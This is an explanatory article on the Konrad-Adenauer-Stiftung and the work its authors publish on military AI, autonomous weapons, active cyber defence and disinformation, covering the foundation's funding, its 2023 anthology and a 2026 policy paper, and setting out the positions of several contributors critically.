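# The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung on military AI, autonomous weapons and cyber defence

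## What is the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, and whose views on military AI does it publish?

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) is a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the country's main centre-right party. It runs seminars, awards scholarships, keeps an archive of Christian Democratic history, maintains offices abroad and works as a think tank. Since about 2019 its publications and events have also covered artificial intelligence in the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), weapons that can pick and attack targets by themselves, and defence against cyberattacks. Most of the people who write on these subjects for KAS are outside contributors with differing aims, including generals, members of parliament, arms executives, engineers and ethicists.

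### A party's foundation on public money

Each of the long-established German parties has a political foundation. A federal law of December 2023, the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt*, sets the rules for these foundations. A party can recognise only one foundation, and both must agree to the tie. The foundation must be independent of the party in law and in fact, and must keep a proper distance from it. It may apply for federal money if the party has entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, as a full parliamentary group in at least three successive terms, and if the foundation actively supports the democratic constitutional order. The parties' average results in the last four federal elections determine how most of the money is split. The law names six foundations, including KAS for the CDU, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung for the Social Democrats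 and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung for the Greens.

According to an older Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung page about its finances, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1986, before the law was passed, that general grants to the foundations were constitutional only if the foundations worked independently of their parties. The court distinguished the foundations, which offer political education to anyone who wants it, from the parties, which compete for power.

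The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) grew out of an educational society dating from 1955 and took the name of Konrad Adenauer, the first federal chancellor, in 1964. On its *About Us* page, KAS calls itself politically affiliated with the CDU but "financially and organisationally independent", meaning independent of the party. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*, the federal government supplied €203.8 million of its roughly €216 million in income in 2023, or about 94%. For 2025, KAS budgeted €205.4 million in federal money out of €213.5 million.

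More than half of the 2023 spending, €119.2 million, went to international cooperation. According to an older account by the foundation, it pays for research, publications, conferences and staff largely from a separate general grant for political education, which the interior ministry administers. *Finanzierung der parteinahen Stiftungen im Jahr 2024* (2025), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Bundestag, lists that grant at €44.3 million for KAS in 2024. KAS also received about €90,000 from the defence ministry's budget that year, too little to suggest that the ministry finances the foundation's work on the Bundeswehr. The same answer puts KAS's share of the money for political foundations at 27.6% from 2026, still the largest of any foundation.

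Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer has chaired KAS since 1 January 2026. The general meeting elected her on 19 December 2025, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ambassador for our values and democracy*. She succeeded Norbert Lammert, a former president of the Bundestag who had held the post since 2018. Kramp-Karrenbauer led the CDU from 2018 to 2021 and from 2019 to 2021 was defence minister, running the ministry that KAS's authors address. In March 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Board of Directors* also included Friedrich Merz, federal chancellor and CDU chairman, the party's secretary general Carsten Linnemann, the parliamentary group's chairman Jens Spahn and the head of the chancellery, Thorsten Frei. KAS and the CDU are legally separate, but the same people may hold posts in both.

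### The works, in order

The earliest trace of KAS's views on military AI is a second-hand account from March 2019. *Bundeswehr* (2019), in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt, quoted KAS as criticising the federal government's November 2018 AI strategy for not linking AI to security policy, although comparable Russian and American documents did. KAS saw two dangers in this omission, lethal autonomous weapons and cyberattacks that use AI.

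On 21 June 2023 the University of Bonn hosted a panel on the KAS anthology by Lammert and Koch, in English *Bundeswehr of the Future*. The anthology's page on the KAS website is dated 6 July 2023. The book has nine chapters, all but one with several contributions, on how the armed forces can use AI responsibly. Many of the contributions discuss Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the project began earlier. Kramp-Karrenbauer writes in the foreword that the letter inviting her to contribute arrived a few days before the invasion.

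In June 2024 KAS held an online discussion on whether the Bundeswehr needs a combat force for drones. In autumn 2025 it brought together more than 50 experts for a workshop on military AI, run with the Bundeswehr University Munich and the Estonian Military Academy. The workshop led to a policy paper in March 2026, *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for defence and resilience"), in which Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues call for the Bundeswehr to adopt AI faster and to develop it with industry.

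KAS has also interviewed the political scientist Frank Sauer, who wrote a chapter of the anthology, and made a podcast episode with the drone researcher Ulrike Franke. Its *Bundeswehr* page links to an interactive web publication on AI in the world's armed forces and advertises seminars for soldiers, which are usually closed to the public and held for a single unit. About 1,000 members of the Bundeswehr attended KAS seminars on NATO, deterrence and defence in 2024.

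The Bonn event shows what a KAS panel looks like. According to the programme, CASSIS's *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), Lammert gave a welcome together with Wolfram Hilz, director of CASSIS, the university's centre for security studies. Three people then discussed the book:

- Wolfgang Koch, its co-editor, chief scientist at a Fraunhofer institute that does defence research;
- Lieutenant General Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the Luftwaffe and another of its contributors;
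- Anja Dahlmann of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, who had not written for it.

Vanessa Vohs, a researcher on a defence-AI project at the Bundeswehr University Munich, moderated the discussion. The organisers asked where the limits of military AI lie, how ethics and law should treat autonomy in weapons, what part humans will play on a future battlefield, and how AI could help to win a war. A defence researcher, a general and a peace researcher could be expected to weigh these questions differently, and KAS did not commit itself to any of their answers by putting them on one stage.

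### Who writes

Thirty-eight people contributed to the anthology. The largest political group among them is from the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). Lammert and Kramp-Karrenbauer introduce the book, and four members of the Bundestag wrote or co-wrote chapters: Markus Grübel, Johann Wadephul and Serap Güler of the CDU and Florian Hahn of the CSU. A notable contributor from outside these parties is Eva Högl of the Social Democrats (SPD), who was then the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, responsible for monitoring the treatment of soldiers on behalf of the Bundestag. No politician from the Greens or the Free Democrats, who then governed with the SPD, contributed.

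Seven serving officers took part, including four generals and an admiral, all in posts where they dealt with such questions in practice. Major General Wolfgang Gäbelein headed the Bundeswehr's planning office, and Major General Michael Färber was responsible for planning its digitalisation. Industry was also well represented. The heads of the digital association Bitkom and of the security and defence industry's association each co-wrote a chapter, as did Florian Keisinger of Airbus. Michael Schöllhorn, the chief executive of Airbus Defence and Space, wrote one alone. Airbus is a main contractor for the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a new fighter aircraft with accompanying drones. Keisinger helped set up a working group on the responsible use of technology in that project, and Koch is a member. Both men therefore have professional reasons to think that responsible design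 can solve much of the problem, though that is no argument against their view.

The critical contributors come mostly from universities and from church work with the armed forces. Sauer, of the Bundeswehr University Munich, asks for national rules on autonomy in weapons. The philosopher Markus Gabriel writes on the ethics of AI. Two theologians also contributed. Veronika Bock directs a centre for ethical education in the armed forces, and Hartwig von Schubert is a former military dean. Bock is the most openly sceptical of the four about letting a machine decide to kill. Authors from Israel, France and the United States add comparisons with other countries. No group that campaigns against autonomous weapons is represented.

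Three of the politicians joined the government when Merz formed his cabinet in May 2025, two years after the book. Wadephul became foreign minister, and Güler and Hahn became ministers of state in his ministry, which also conducts Germany's arms control diplomacy. Their appointments are not evidence that the book shaped German policy, and the chapters give little reason to think it did. Wadephul wrote about making the Bundeswehr the strongest conventional NATO force in Europe, and Hahn about Germany's dependence on the United States, Russia and China. Only Güler wrote mainly about AI, and she dealt with what citizens owe their armed forces when those forces buy and use it.

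The 2026 paper has far fewer authors. Natascha Zowislo-Grünewald, a professor of corporate communication at the Bundeswehr University Munich, wrote it with Franz Beitzinger, Ferdinand Gehringer and Dierk Spreen. In the anthology, she had argued that the German public is more willing to support a strong defence than politicians assume. Gehringer has worked for KAS as an adviser on internal and cyber security. The title page of the German paper lists Zowislo-Grünewald first, but the foundation's English summary in *More AI for Defence and Resilience* credits only Beitzinger, Gehringer and Spreen.

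### When a text counts as a KAS position

The 2026 paper appeared in *Analysen & Argumente* ("Analyses and Arguments"), a series that KAS says informs readers about "important positions of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung". No comparable statement accompanies the anthology, so the paper is the nearest thing to an official KAS line on military AI. This reading needs some caution, because the recommendations are those of four named authors, and KAS also calls it a discussion paper and credits the workshop with identifying the areas for action.

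KAS also writes in its own name on its Bundeswehr page, where it says that modern technologies, some of them based on AI, must become an important part of the Bundeswehr's reform. It adds that Germany urgently needs to think about how AI can bring a military advantage, what role people keep in its use, and what law and morality require. The page leaves these questions open and contains no proposal for what an autonomous weapon may or may not do.

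The anthology's chapters, by contrast, express the views of the people who signed them. Lammert's introduction carries some of the foundation's authority because he was its chair when he co-edited the book. The chapters do not form a single position. Sauer wants a national guideline for autonomy in weapon systems, while Hans Christoph Atzpodien and Nawal Solh, writing from the defence industry's side, ask whether European AI rules might restrict industry too much. Kramp-Karrenbauer wrote her foreword as a former minister, years before she became the foundation's chair, so it is not a statement by the foundation's head.

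Guests in interviews and podcasts express their own views, as do speakers on panels. A newspaper reported the 2019 criticism of the AI strategy and attributed it to "the foundation", so it is safest to treat it as a position that KAS reportedly took.

### Autonomy, LAWS and Innere Führung

Autonomy in weapon systems means that people delegate the critical functions to a machine. These functions are selecting a target and using force against it, not flying, steering or navigating. A drone that follows its route unaided but waits for an operator to choose the target and give the order to fire is not autonomous in this sense, however much AI it contains.

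A weapon can also have autonomy without any recent AI. The United States fielded the Patriot air defence system in the 1980s, and the Bundeswehr operates it too. In automatic mode, its radar tracks approaching objects, its computer classifies them and ranks the threats, and the system launches interceptors unless the crew intervenes. This mode exists because an incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision. The risk became clear in the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

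Diplomats usually speak of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary devices. Bock uses "LAWS" for fully autonomous systems, also known as "combat robots", and in 2023 she saw little prospect that states would soon agree on a definition or a ban. Sauer's chapter is about "autonomy in weapon systems", a function that many weapons can have, including Patriot. This wording shifts the question from which type of weapon to prohibit to when and where people may switch the function on.

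Innere Führung, literally "inner leadership", is the Bundeswehr's leadership doctrine. KAS's English pages use that translation, but also "inner guidance" and apparently even "internal command and control", which suggests something different, so the German name is clearer. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung anthology, Bernhard Rohleder and Stephan Ursuleac of Bitkom trace the doctrine to January 1950, when three former Wehrmacht generals discussed how to build new German forces and concluded that structure and equipment would not be enough. That October, a council of 15 military experts, which Adenauer had appointed, set down the basic ideas in a memorandum at Himmerod. Soldiers were to uphold human rights and affirm the democratic order they defended.

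From this came the ideal of the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps a citizen's conscience and stays bound by the constitution. Grübel and Müller, in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, ground the ideal in the constitution's protection of human dignity. AI strains this ideal when a computer recommends the use of force, because the soldier must still answer for it. Major General André Bodemann and Lieutenant Colonel Peter Popp insist in their chapter that this responsibility stays with the individual. Högl and her co-author Sebastian Jüngst propose as a rule of thumb that there should be as much Innere Führung in AI as possible, and as much AI in Innere Führung as necessary. The anthology's editors also ask engineers to build machines that keep their users mentally and emotionally alert, so that soldiers remain able to take responsibility.

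## How do KAS authors want the Bundeswehr and its allies to use AI, including in cyberspace?

### The gap in the 2018 strategy

KAS first asked only that German AI policy take security into account. The criticism that Junge Welt quoted in March 2019 very probably comes from Grabow and Straube (2019), *Bewertung der deutschen KI-Strategie*, a study published by KAS. The study's English page, *Evaluation of the German AI Strategy*, presents it as the third part of a series on national AI strategies. The foundation's summary of the series, *Germany needs to get a move on!*, lists seven improvements, the first of which is to integrate the security sector better, with a view to cyber security and the risks of military AI. The other six concern matters such as education, computing power, venture capital and data. The summary treats military AI as a risk that the government had overlooked and does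 not call for the Bundeswehr to adopt more of it.

Junge Welt, reporting the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's view, replied that the gap was smaller than it looked. A digitalisation board whose remit included military AI had met at the defence ministry on 9 November 2018. Both sides had a point. The ministry was working on AI, but the strategy entailed no measures for the ministry, as the government confirmed in an answer published by the Bundestag. Members of the Bundestag later described the omission as deliberate.

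The drone researcher Ulrike Franke developed the complaint into a comparison of Germany, France and Britain for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. KAS's London office helped pay for the work and held a workshop with ECFR in September 2019. Experts, policymakers and industry representatives from the three countries met there off the record, according to ECFR's *Artificial Intelligence and autonomy in warfare*. ECFR published *Not smart enough* that December.

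Franke placed France and Germany at opposite ends of the European range on military AI. In early 2018 the French defence ministry announced €100 million a year for AI research, and in September 2019 it published the first military AI strategy by a European state. Germany's 47-page national AI strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left military research to the ministries responsible. The German army's development office published a paper on AI in the land forces in October 2019, but one of its authors told Franke privately that the defence ministry was not particularly pleased.

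Franke thought Germans were comfortable discussing military AI only as an arms control issue, and so neglected its uses in reconnaissance, logistics and cyber operations. She feared that joint projects such as the Future Combat Air System could suffer if France pushed AI further than Germany would accept. She suggested that the European Commission draft a coordinating strategy that also set red lines, for instance on LAWS. She also warned of biased training data, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and "flash wars" that escalate faster than people can react.

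### Command decisions and slow procurement

The 2023 anthology is more specific about what the Bundeswehr should do. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, Flotilla Admiral Christian Bock and Major Mathias Schmarsow go through a land commander's work phase by phase. They write from the perspective of the Führungsakademie, the Bundeswehr's staff college. They assume that the side that makes the right decision fastest, and acts on it, will win.

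At present, staff evaluate most sensor data step by step and largely by hand. Some programs already help. One takes terrain data and the expected direction of an attack, and marks where the army's own weapons could stand and fire. These programs do not exchange data, however, so a soldier has to carry results from one to the next. Bock and Schmarsow want to connect them in the following sequence:

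1. **Assessing the situation.** AI recognises enemy weapons in the sensor data and drafts an assessment. It also projects the battle forward, for example to warn that losses or supplies will become a problem.
2. **Preparing a decision.** AI suggests the enemy's likely routes and intentions, sends sensors to collect missing data and proposes courses of action. Officers check the proposals and add what only people can judge, such as morale.
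3. **Deciding.** The commander chooses.
4. **Planning and giving orders.** AI turns the decision into a plan and sends each unit its part.

Bock and Schmarsow would leave the first step almost entirely to the machine. They see no legal or purely military reason for a person to supervise it, as long as the commander considers the results critically. They say a person must make any decision that may lead to lethal force, partly because an enemy could predict a fully automated process.

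The weakness of this division of labour is that a commander who receives a finished assessment, a forecast and a short list of options can choose only among what the machine has supplied. Bock and Schmarsow write that AI suffers only from bad data, while people make more mistakes as they speed up. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, is more cautious. Her study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, found that noisy data can make commanders more uncertain and that shorter deadlines impair their judgement. Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable element of military AI, because they fall for phishing, have biases and may lose skills as they hand over tasks. She therefore wants NATO to train its commanders in AI continuously and to keep rehearsed backup systems for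 passing on information. Bock and Schmarsow also ask for redundant communications, but their plan does not include practising without AI.

The KAS authors say everything else depends on a single AI strategy for the whole Bundeswehr, which they want to base on the federal AI strategy. The government's own answer shows that the federal strategy offered little basis for one.

In *Innere Führung vor dem Hintergrund der Digitalisierung*, Rohleder and Ursuleac want the Bundeswehr to have quicker and more flexible contracting, uniform IT and a way for soldiers to put forward their own needs and ideas. They also expect suppliers to disclose their supply chains and avoid software that nobody outside the company can inspect. In the 20th century, they write, each service could develop its equipment separately, but tanks, ships and aircraft have since become mobile data centres that must work together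 across NATO and the EU. They add that civilian companies now set the pace of innovation, while the Bundeswehr runs many projects in parallel with different contacts for each.

Rohleder and Ursuleac both represent industry. Some members of Bitkom, which Rohleder runs, stand to gain from faster contracts. He had already criticised the federal strategy in November 2019, when Bitkom (2019) quoted him as calling its implementation disappointing and its €500 million a year modest. The chapter cites a survey of 70 defence companies in which half named AI as a decisive technology, which is better evidence of what suppliers expect to sell than of what soldiers need. It also puts the error rate of AI image analysis at under 3%, against about 5% for people, but names no test. The figures therefore do not show how well a system would recognise a camouflaged vehicle, though the chapter's complaint about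 procurement does not depend on them.

### The 2026 paper's diagnosis and remedies

In KAS's English summary, Beitzinger and colleagues call AI "a must" because, they say, only AI can repel attacks that use AI. The 2026 paper came out of a one-day workshop on 30 October 2025, with 53 participants from research, business, administration, politics and the armed forces in Germany and Estonia. Three of the paper's four authors work at the Bundeswehr University institute that co-hosted the workshop, and Gehringer had left KAS for a consultancy by the time the paper appeared.

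Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues find gaps at every stage from the sensor to the supply chain:

| Area | What is missing | What the authors propose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Data lie in separate stores, and coverage is thin in the air, at sea and under water. Small drones can go unnoticed at low altitude. | A strategic data pool with a duty to supply data, and links to NATO's joint reconnaissance |
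| Decisions | Decision cycles are slow, tools are a patchwork, and cloud computing for operations is largely absent. | AI assistance with routine work, such as spotting changes in images and listing possible targets |
| Weapons | Shooting down drones costs too much, and responsibility for drone defence inside Germany is unclear. | More drones per operator, and weapons that can act alone within an engagement box |
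| Organisation | Years pass between a concept and its use, and administrators hardly use AI. | Direct contract awards, short innovation partnerships and a military agency for breakthrough technology |
| Supply | Computing power is scarce, supply chains are fragile, and there is no reserve of hardware. | Sovereign AI models and more European capacity |

The authors want the Bundeswehr to use direct awards, which are contracts given without a competitive tender, for short partnerships that bring a technology to a specified stage of maturity. This saves time but removes the competition that would show whether another supplier was better or cheaper. "Sovereign" models, including large language models, would reduce the Bundeswehr's dependence on foreign suppliers, though the authors would allow commercial components in sealed-off systems where that makes sense.

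The authors also want the bodies responsible for internal and external security to exchange data more freely, on a sound legal basis, because they argue that hybrid attacks begin long before a formal state of defence. They give this proposal only a few lines, although it is one of their most far-reaching, since German law deliberately separates the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces.

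The authors propose binding governance rules with defined roles and levels of approval. An ethics board would oversee the use of AI, and "red teams" would attack the Bundeswehr's own systems to find their faults. A human-in-command standard would set out who may decide and how a person can override the machine. It would also require audit trails, records from which an investigator can later reconstruct a decision. They also propose a professional ethos modelled on the Hippocratic oath. Developers, operators and users would be liable for errors, but the authors do not say how to divide liability when, for example, an officer relies on a wrong classification.

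Their most contentious argument is that the Bundeswehr applies the precautionary principle too rigidly. This principle holds that people should guard against serious harm from a technology even before the danger is proven. They say that overcautious leaders and a low tolerance for mistakes stifle new ideas, and they want the Bundeswehr to improve systems by using them instead of waiting for a perfect solution. They claim that questioning the principle would encourage innovation in peacetime and allow a robust defence in a conflict, while still letting the Bundeswehr meet its ethical and legal obligations.

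They are right that delay carries risks too, especially if an enemy does not wait. But learning from mistakes suits software that drafts administrative documents, where a clerk can correct a bad draft, much better than a program that lists possible targets, where some mistakes could kill people. They recommend AI for both tasks without saying how much caution each deserves. The red teams, certification and audit trails they propose are also precautions, so they seem to object to how strictly the Bundeswehr applies the principle. They neither define the principle nor give an example of a project it delayed.

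A workshop can show what informed people from different professions think is wrong, and the participants probably knew of problems that no public document records. But readers cannot tell how many of them supported each proposal or where the Germans and Estonians differed. The paper's five notes all explain terms, and none gives evidence for a capability gap. The paper has no cost estimates, timetables or test results, and no indication of whether a ministry with limited money should start with the data pool or with drone detection. It works best as an agenda, and turning it into a plan would take further studies.

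*Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* (Werner 2026) offers a way to rank such proposals. Frank Werner works at the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies, the Bundeswehr's think tank in Hamburg, so his study is independent of KAS but not of the armed forces. He borrows a test from the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who studied past military revolutions and found that new technology transformed warfare only when armed forces also built it into their weapons, changed how they fought and reorganised themselves.

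By this measure, Werner finds that the Bundeswehr has made a start. It has decided to buy loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it) and has set up an innovation centre in Erding. But it still seems to treat AI as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts. Werner agrees with the KAS authors that organisation matters most, but he gives more weight to ethics. He devotes more space to it than to any other topic because he thinks the public will accept a comprehensive AI doctrine only if it has a firm moral basis.

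### Cyberattacks and disinformation

Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues find that political leaders, civilian bodies and the armed forces lack a lasting shared view of current threats in cyberspace. They want one that updates in real time, with AI helping to detect attacks, trace them to the attackers and limit the damage. To detect attacks, they propose automated searches for anomalies, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. They also want regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers attack the Bundeswehr's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

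Attributing a cyberattack is harder to automate than detecting one, because attackers can work through other people's computers and imitate another group's tools. Kunertova adds that as military AI grows more complex, it becomes difficult to tell foreign interference from an ordinary system failure. A false attribution in a shared picture could mislead every institution that relies on it. The KAS authors do not say how certain an attribution must be, or whether a person has to confirm it before countermeasures begin.

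States can also leave attacks to criminals or volunteers and deny any part in them. KAS held a panel on such "digital proxies" on 15 February 2025, an official side event of the Munich Security Conference. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Catch me if you can #CyberEdition* (2025), Bruno Kahl, then president of the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, gave the keynote. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, the defence ministry's chief information officer, and Pavlina Pavlova of the American think tank New America also spoke. Gehringer wrote KAS's report on the event.

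The 2026 authors also want to use AI against disinformation, in a cycle of five steps. AI would first track topics and networks on social media as a campaign spreads. Planners would then divide the audience into groups and compare different messages. In the third step, AI would help produce text, images, audio and video, including synthetic media. The fourth step, distribution, would combine automated debunking, such as fact checks, with "prebunking", which warns people about a false claim before they meet it. The last step is to measure the material's effect and feed the results back into the training data. The authors also see an offensive, deterrent purpose in this.

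Disinformation campaigns can also divide an audience into groups and send each its own synthetic material. Whether such messaging is disinformation depends on whether the content is true and whether the sender is open about who is speaking. The authors call for fact-checking and credible narratives, but do not say whether the Bundeswehr would always identify itself or whether it might address Germans as well as foreign audiences. In the anthology, Rohleder and Ursuleac had warned of a related danger in soldiers' political education, where leaders could use AI to select information that produces the behaviour they want. This would undermine the free formation of opinion on which Innere Führung depends.

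### Should Germany disrupt an attacker's systems?

The shared cyber picture in the 2026 paper is also meant to support active cyber defence, which means measures that reach beyond one's own networks to disrupt or expose an attacker. *Von der Defensive zur Cyberoffensive?* (Schmoldt 2024) traces the German dispute over these measures. The federal government distinguishes active cyber defence, which manipulates or disrupts the systems used in an attack, from a "hackback", which could hit any of the attacker's systems in retaliation. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected hackbacks on principle.

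Critics doubt that the distinction holds in practice. They point to a confidential four-stage plan, parts of which the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk made public in 2019. In the first two stages, the authorities divert or block data traffic. In the third they may enter foreign networks and delete or change data, and in the fourth they may shut systems down. Schmoldt cites the cyber security researcher Sven Herpig among those who regard such measures as essentially hackbacks. KAS has also published Herpig's *Die Beantwortung von staatlich verantworteten Cyberoperationen* (2021), on how to respond to cyber operations for which states are responsible.

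Another objection is constitutional, because averting danger is mainly a task of the German states. In 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, and the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, raised the possibility of amending the constitution to strengthen cyber defence, and the National Security Strategy of 2023 made such an amendment a goal. Giving the task to the BND would raise a further problem, because it collects intelligence but has no powers to act on it. Kahl had nevertheless said years before the Munich panel that the BND had the technical means and was available.

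In August 2025 Gehringer, who was still at KAS, answered some of these concerns in a memo with Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations. They conceded that entering foreign systems may violate another state's sovereignty, set a bad precedent, damage uninvolved systems and provoke escalation. They also conceded that agencies might lack legitimacy if they acted without a clear legal basis or enough parliamentary control. But they thought Germany could manage the risks if the government first defined active cyber defence and decided what effects it wanted.

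Gehringer and Weber distinguished technical, cognitive, legal and socioeconomic effects, and proposed a "toolbox" that lists the effects, opportunities and risks of each measure. If hackers attacked the power supply, for example, officials could shut down the servers that control the attack, which would work at once but might harm others. They could also feed the attackers misleading data, at some risk of escalation, or consult other governments, which is slower but adds legitimacy. Gehringer and Weber argued that a fixed procedure for choosing among these options would make the choice more legitimate.

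Gehringer and Weber's main example is Operation Cronos in 2024, in which police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit and put a police banner on its website. LockBit carried out hardly any new attacks in the next two months, which they take as a sign of deterrence. But the police had also seized the group's equipment, so LockBit may only have been unable to operate normally. LockBit is also a criminal group, and they claim a deterrent effect only for non-state attackers.

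The toolbox would help officials compare options, but it cannot give them legal powers they lack under the constitution or reliably predict damage to third parties. Schmoldt recalls that a cyberattack on a satellite network, aimed at Ukrainian military and police communications at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, also cut off remote monitoring of almost 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Military planners do not necessarily regard cyber operations as the mild option. At Kunertova's workshop in Washington, experts considered how NATO should respond to a mass drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and ranked cyber operations below even kinetic strikes.

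In *Reaktionsfähigkeit stärken*, published by the Greens' Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Bacherle and Locher (2026) treat cyberattacks and disinformation as a task for digital foreign policy. They want to deter attacks through diplomatic responses, alongside coordinated cyber defence.

It is also undecided who would carry out active cyber defence. The government defines the Bundeswehr's own task as defending against cyberattacks that cross the threshold of armed conflict. Below that threshold, the main candidates are the BND, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Office for Information Security. Gehringer and Weber proposed entrusting the toolbox to an upgraded National Cyber Defence Centre but left the question of which agencies should receive powers to act for further debate. The 2026 authors include active cyber defence among their proposals for the Bundeswehr but do not say which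 agency would conduct it.

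## How much may a weapon decide for itself?

### Responsibility and dignity

The anthology's other contributors on weapons and ethics agree with Bodemann and Popp that a person must answer for whatever a machine does in war. Grübel and Müller consider AI in weapons compatible with Innere Führung as long as people keep both responsibility and control. The contributors disagree about what a person must know and be able to do for that responsibility to be more than a formality.

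In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the anthology's closing chapter, Koch calls machines "objects, never subjects". They can extend human perception and action far beyond their natural limits, but only people perceive intelligently and act on their own responsibility. AI therefore becomes dangerous, he argues, through "natural stupidity", by which he means people's refusal to take responsibility and bear it knowingly. He wants soldiers to learn the strengths and weaknesses of their machines and to develop a "digital ethos" that helps them use the machines rightly in a given situation.

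In another chapter of the anthology by Lammert and Koch, Koch argues that the question of responsibility arises long before anyone fires a weapon, starting with the demand that engineers design military equipment so that people can always use it responsibly.

Koch's argument establishes who must answer for what a machine does, but not how many decisions people may leave to it. A landmine is also an object, and the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. Koch's design principle needs a test for whether users understand and control a machine well enough.

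Veronika Bock doubts that fully autonomous weapons would make combat more humane, as advocates claim on the grounds that machines have no emotions and withstand more strain than soldiers. She starts from the dignity of the people a weapon might kill. Human dignity, which the German constitution protects, forbids turning people into objects or subjecting them to an instrumental calculation. She also cites the American analyst Paul Scharre, who calls the decision about life and death the core of the soldier's profession. She argues that a purely algorithmic process leaves out the ethical side of that decision, and that empathy disappears as soldiers move further away from it. In a chapter on the ethics of AI, also published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Markus Gabriel adds that people have dignity above all because they make value judgements, and not only as possible objects of a military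 operation.

An artillery crew that shells a position several kilometres away does not weigh the life of each soldier there either, and the law of war allows it. The argument from dignity therefore cannot require individual consideration for everyone who dies in war. It is most persuasive against weapons that select human targets on their own, and weak against systems that shoot down missiles.

### Sauer's case for a national rule

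In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, Sauer thinks the Bundeswehr should keep using autonomy in Patriot and in the combat systems of its frigates, because it shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it. He worries that autonomy could spread, without rules, to many other uses, and he sees three risks in this.

One risk is a gap in responsibility. If a weapon chose its own targets and caused unlawful suffering among civilians, it might be unclear who was to blame. Another risk is the violation of human dignity, which for Sauer includes the dignity of enemy soldiers, even though the law of war permits killing them. He grants that the dead may not care whether a person or an algorithm killed them. But he argues that a society that leaves killing to machines, except in self-defence, no longer has it on its conscience and may give up basic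 humanitarian principles.

The third risk is a "flash war", an escalation too fast for people to stop, which Franke had also warned of. Sauer compares it to a flash crash on the financial markets, where trading algorithms react to one another in ways nobody foresaw. More accurate weapons would not remove this danger, because two systems can each hit the right target and still start a war that neither side wanted.

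Sauer wanted Germany to adopt a strategy on autonomous weapons without waiting for the United Nations. Three successive coalition agreements had rejected weapons outside human control, yet the Bundeswehr had no up-to-date, binding strategy for its own use of autonomy. The United States had had a directive on the subject since 2012, and France had adopted a report by its defence ministry's ethics committee. Sauer thought the lack of a strategy weakened Germany's influence abroad and hampered joint projects such as the Future Combat Air System, whose partners need common standards for testing and certification. He defended three theses to show that the gap would be easy to close.

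His first thesis is that experts agree on the concept. Attempts to define autonomous weapons by lethality, the ability to learn or similar criteria failed, he writes, because regulators could not apply them. Almost every weapon will eventually be able to select and attack targets at the push of a button, and the function may be spread over a network of sensors and launchers. The useful question is whether a human or a machine does each task, when and where.

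There is less agreement than Sauer suggests. In the same book, Grübel and Müller want to distinguish clearly between automated weapons, which carry out if-then commands that people have programmed, and autonomous ones, which assess a situation, decide and learn from the result. The defence ministry (BMVg) still built on that definition of autonomy in its AI directive, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

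Sauer's second thesis is that the form of regulation is clear. The Bundeswehr would have to keep meaningful human control over all its weapons. Both the design of a weapon and the way soldiers use it must allow a person to understand the situation, foresee the weapon's effects and control them at any time. The effects must also be traceable to that person, for legal and ethical reasons. Sauer stresses that meaningful human control does not mean remote control.

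Germany would in turn renounce the use of weapons that cannot ensure such control, whether because of their design or during use. It would also renounce weapons directed exclusively at people, with target profiles based on facial features, body temperature, gait or other biometric traits. The Bundeswehr would then translate these rules into procedures for each setting.

The third thesis is that regulation brings no military disadvantage, which follows because Sauer wants to prohibit so little. He says autonomous anti-personnel weapons are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and that it could use all other autonomous weapons against military targets as long as people kept control. So it would hardly matter militarily that other countries don't accept such rules. He adds that machines cope badly with uncertainty in new and complex situations, and that infantry might want to choose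 targets themselves for their own protection.

This is the most doubtful of the theses, because Sauer does not discuss jamming. If an enemy blocks radio signals, a weapon that has to wait for a soldier's confirmation could become useless, while the enemy's own unregulated weapons keep working. How much of a disadvantage it is to keep control depends on how often this happens and whether the soldiers have other means of attack.

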